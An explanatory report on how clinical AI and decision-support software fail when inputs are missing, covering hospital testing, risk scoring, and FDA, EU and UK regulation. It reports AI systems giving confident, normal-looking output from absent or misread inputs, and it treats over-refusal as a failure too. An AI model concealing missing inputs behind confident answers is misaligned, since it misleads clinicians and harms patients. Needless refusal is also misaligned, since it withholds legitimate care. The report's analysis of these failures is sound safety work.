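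*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) recommends that hospitals test AI systems periodically and independently of the vendor, using random, corrupted and otherwise faulty inputs. It compares these tests to the regular beam measurements that radiotherapy departments make.

Passing a small test is weak evidence that a system is safe. If a system gives no unsafe answers in $n$ altered cases, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For 100 cases, that limit is 3%. A hospital that wants to rule out a rate above 1% needs about 300 cases with no unsafe answers.

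Deleting values also differs from how they go missing in practice. If nobody took a blood sample, the lactate, troponin and potassium results are all missing, so some deletion tests should remove groups of inputs together. The patients differ too, because a tester can delete only results that exist, and doctors tend to order tests for the patients they are worried about. The error rate in a deletion test therefore poorly predicts the error rate on the ward. The test should better predict how often the software answers without a warning, because that depends more on the software's design.

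### When the more accurate system is less safe

Suppose a hospital tests two systems on 1,000 cases, of which 800 are complete and 200 lack one decisive input. These results are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, complete cases | 24 of 800 (3%) | 39 of 780 (5%) |
| Right answers, all cases | 926 | 748 |
| Coverage | 100% | 79% |
| Error on all answered cases | 74 of 1,000 (7.4%) | 42 of 790 (5.3%) |
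| Answers given without the needed input | 200 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Needless abstentions | 0 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Withheld cases that nobody followed up in time | – | 12 of 210 |

System A gave more right answers overall, but it answered every incomplete case without a warning, and 50 of those answers were wrong. A doctor would have no way to tell which ones. A buyer who tested only complete records would not see these errors and would choose System A.

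Penalising wrong answers may not change the ranking. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention none, System A still scores higher unless the penalty for each wrong answer is more than about 5.6 points. The hospital should look at the separate counts as well as any combined score. It should also report complete and incomplete cases separately, because the tester chose the mix, and a different mix would change overall coverage and error.

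The last row shows whether System B's caution helps patients. With 12 cases lost, 54 patients end up with a wrong answer or none under System B, compared with 74 under System A. If nobody followed up the withheld cases, System B's figure would be 252. A test on stored records can't measure lost cases because no staff are there to respond. The hospital could have staff work through some altered cases in a training copy of its record system, then keep counting lost cases after the software goes live.

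### Scoring the risk

Failure mode and effects analysis helps a hospital decide which failures to address first. Staff map a process step by step, list how each step could fail, and give each failure three scores from 1 to 10. Occurrence $O$ measures how often it happens, severity $S$ how bad the result would be, and $D$ how hard the failure is to detect. The product is the risk priority number:

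$$RPN = O \times S \times D$$

Mercolli and colleagues adapt a version of this method from radiotherapy. On its scales, an occurrence score of 10 means the failure happens more than 5% of the time, and a detection score of 10 means staff catch it at most 20% of the time. Their example is an AI that helps to read scans, for instance by finding tumours.

| Cause of a faulty prediction | $O$ | $S$ | $D$ | $RPN$ |
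|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Unstable ("non-robust") model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

Mercolli and colleagues give improper input a low score because they assume the data connection is fairly reliable and won't send an MRI scan to a model that expects another type of scan. They also expect staff to recognise the faulty output fairly easily if this does happen.

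The second assumption is too optimistic for many systems. The Moorfields retinal software produced referral suggestions in the usual format from scans it had misread, and language models have written normal-looking reports on X-rays they never received. If staff can't see that the input was unsuitable, $D$ should be 10, as it is for the unstable model. $S$ should arguably also be 8, since a missed tumour is equally serious whatever caused the miss. The result is then $2 \times 8 \times 10 = 160$.

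The occurrence figure may also be too low for risk scores, because missing values were common in the Swedish intensive care admissions described earlier. Not every missing value is decisive, but if decisive ones affect more than 5% of patients, $O$ is 10 and the risk priority number is 800, compared with 240 for the unstable model. A check that stops the calculation and reports which value is missing could lower $D$ to 1 and the risk priority number to 80.

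The numbers are only a rough guide. Mercolli and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are subjective and question whether multiplying them is meaningful. A rare, catastrophic and undetectable failure scores 100 ($1 \times 10 \times 10$), which is less than the 120 ($10 \times 4 \times 3$) for a frequent, moderate failure that staff usually notice.

They also suggest that a hospital can lower $D$ by improving how doctors review the AI's output, for example by requiring two people to sign off. That may work, but given how often doctors accept wrong answers, the hospital should measure the effect before it changes the score. If the vendor won't disclose its own risk assessment, they advise the hospital to assume the worst.

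### What the FDA recommends for decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act, passed in 2016, excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results or guidelines.
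3. It gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. For the fourth criterion, it recommends that the software's output show relevant unknowns, such as "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". In one example, software that lists treatments for kidney failure indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. In another, software that uses a lung patient's daily step count points out the days without data.

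This is the most direct official advice on missing inputs, but it has little force. It recommends that developers show when inputs are missing, but not that they withhold the answer, and developers may meet the criterion in another way. It describes software that falls outside device regulation. The FDA does not review such software before sale, so in practice developers mostly judge for themselves whether they have followed the advice.

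The table gives the FDA's position on several kinds of software.

| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Lists guideline treatments for a doctor to consider | Not a device if it meets all four criteria |
| Predicts long-term heart risk for a doctor from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if the other criteria are met |
| Predicts a heart event in the next 24 hours | Device |
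| Raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device |
| Diagnoses from an image or heart tracing | Device |
| Gives recommendations to patients or carers | Device, though other FDA policies exempt some low-risk functions from enforcement |

The chest-pain software that counts a missing troponin result as zero would probably be a device, because the FDA's examples of devices include software that uses ECG reports and cardiac enzyme results to identify possible heart attacks. A program that estimates long-term heart risk might avoid device rules as long as it lets the doctor see the basis for its result, even if it fills in a missing blood pressure.

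Device makers have binding but general duties, such as controlling their designs and reporting serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The FDA's more specific guidance on AI-enabled devices, which covers inputs and known limitations, has been in draft since January 2025. An FDA agenda lists it among the lower-priority documents to be completed. The final version would still consist of recommendations.

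Hospitals also build models for their own use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed a separate law for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices.

### The dispute over the January 2026 change

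Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software generally stayed outside device regulation only if it offered a doctor several options. Since January 2026, the agency has not intended to enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

Supporters regard this as a correction. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes earlier complaints, including from the chairman of the Senate health committee, that the 2022 guidance added conditions with no basis in the law and held back useful software. In practice, a rule that demands a list also encourages developers to add unsuitable drugs when only one suits the patient.

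Others object to how the FDA made the change. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did not seek public comment, although it usually does for changes that are more than minor. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) adds that the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the next day, and calls the two changes together a significant shift.

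The main problem in unsafe failures is that missing information can make one option look like the only appropriate one. The FDA's examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic. If the patient's record omits a penicillin allergy, penicillin may appear to be the only sensible choice. A list of options might at least prompt the doctor to ask why the alternatives are there, although a list built from the same incomplete record can also mislead.

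The change does not exempt software for critical, time-sensitive decisions. The FDA still holds that this software fails the fourth criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The agency cites automation bias, including failures to act when the software gives no prompt. The objection therefore applies mainly to slower decisions, where the doctor has time to check the advice but may not do so.

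### Proposed tests for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, such as language models. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not guidance, and changes no rules. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy, lists ten proposed areas of testing. Several concern the behaviour of a system that lacks information:

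- whether it asks follow-up questions or settles on a diagnosis too soon,
- whether it recognises implausible values,
- whether it expresses uncertainty and defers to clinicians, and
- whether it stays within its intended scope without refusing too much.

False confidence on contested or outdated information and sending everyone to the emergency department would both count as safety failures. Testers would set the pass mark in advance and examine the finished product as patients or doctors use it, not the underlying language model alone. Removing decisive facts from a patient's history would fit well under the test for false confidence, though Innolitics does not list it as a separate test.

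The FDA also proposes trials of increasing realism. In one, the software runs during real care but staff don't see its answers. This would show how often the software abstains on real patients, but not whether anyone acts on an abstention. Sessions with actors playing patients could partly show whether people do.

The agency asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which has campaigned for this, argues that monitoring catches failures that no earlier study can predict. That is plausible for a model that changes after launch, but reviewers would catch unsafe failures only if they saw the inputs as well as the answers, because the answer alone may look sound.

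The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It warns that making rules too strict or too lax could delay patients' access to useful tools.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices, and that formal policy may be months or years away. Until then, device rules will usually not cover a general-purpose chatbot whose maker does not market it for medical use, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The rules therefore give little protection to the woman who asks such a chatbot about her headache.

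Sources disagree on whether any generative AI device is already on the American market. MedTech Dive reports that no device uses the technology in a regulated way, while Innolitics cites a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. They may define such a device differently, since in UpDoc's product generative AI handles the conversation and a fixed protocol runs behind it. This design has a safety advantage because a fixed protocol can halt until it has every required value.

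### European and British rules

European and British law impose broader duties on makers than the FDA's guidance does, but they say less about missing data.

| Rule or standard | Status | What bears on unsuitable inputs |
|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding since May 2021; some older devices have until the end of 2027 or 2028 | Makers must reduce the risk from a single fault and state limits on use |
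| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Binding, but not yet in application for medical devices | Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults; makers must state known limits |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Binding | Devices must be safe for their intended purpose; makers must report serious incidents |
| NHS standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Mandatory for health software in England | Makers and hospitals must each keep a log of hazards and make a safety case |
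| ISO 14971 | Voluntary international standard that regulators widely accept | Makers identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and control the risks |
| BS/AAMI 34971 | Guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning | Covers hazards such as incomplete data and too much trust in the output |

The AI Act comes closest to requiring fail-safe behaviour. It requires systems to be resilient to errors but mentions fail-safe plans only as one way to achieve this. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard its output or stop it, and makers must help them stay aware of automation bias. Where hospitals control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. No provision explicitly requires a system to withhold an answer when a decisive value is missing.

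As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the duties would not apply directly.

In Britain, the NHS standards may be the most useful of these rules in practice, because they bind the hospital as well as the manufacturer. A hospital that installs a risk calculator has to consider how it could harm patients locally, and its hazard log should include problems such as the calculator displaying a low score when a result is missing. British and American regulators are still working on frameworks better suited to generative AI, as RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports.

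ISO 14971 ranks safer design first, protective measures second and warnings in the instructions last. Software that can't calculate a score without a troponin result is therefore better than a manual that tells doctors to check for one. Unlike failure mode and effects analysis, the standard has no separate score for detection, but a failure that staff can't see counts as riskier because it is more likely to end in harm.

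European and British device rules, like those in the United States, depend largely on the maker's stated purpose for a product, so many general chatbots fall outside them too.

### Why incident reports miss these failures

Recalls and incident reports are a poor measure of how often devices answer from inadequate input. If the woman with chest pain went home with a "low risk" score and returned with a heart attack, the hospital would probably record a missed diagnosis. Nobody would learn that the software had no troponin result unless someone checked which values it used. If she turned out to be healthy, the hospital would have no incident to report.

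Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, uses "hazard masking" to describe technical features that accidentally hide a danger or make it ambiguous. The term comes from his analysis of a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Replacing a missing result with a normal one fits the description well.

Tests before sale don't fill the gap in the records. Medical Device Network reports that makers evaluate many AI devices on the American market mainly with past data or fixed benchmarks. The FDA notes that these methods are not designed to predict behaviour in changing, real-world conditions. A hospital can collect better evidence if its software logs, for every output, which inputs were present, how old they were and which missing inputs it filled in. Staff could then count the answers given without a decisive input, including those that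 happened to be right.
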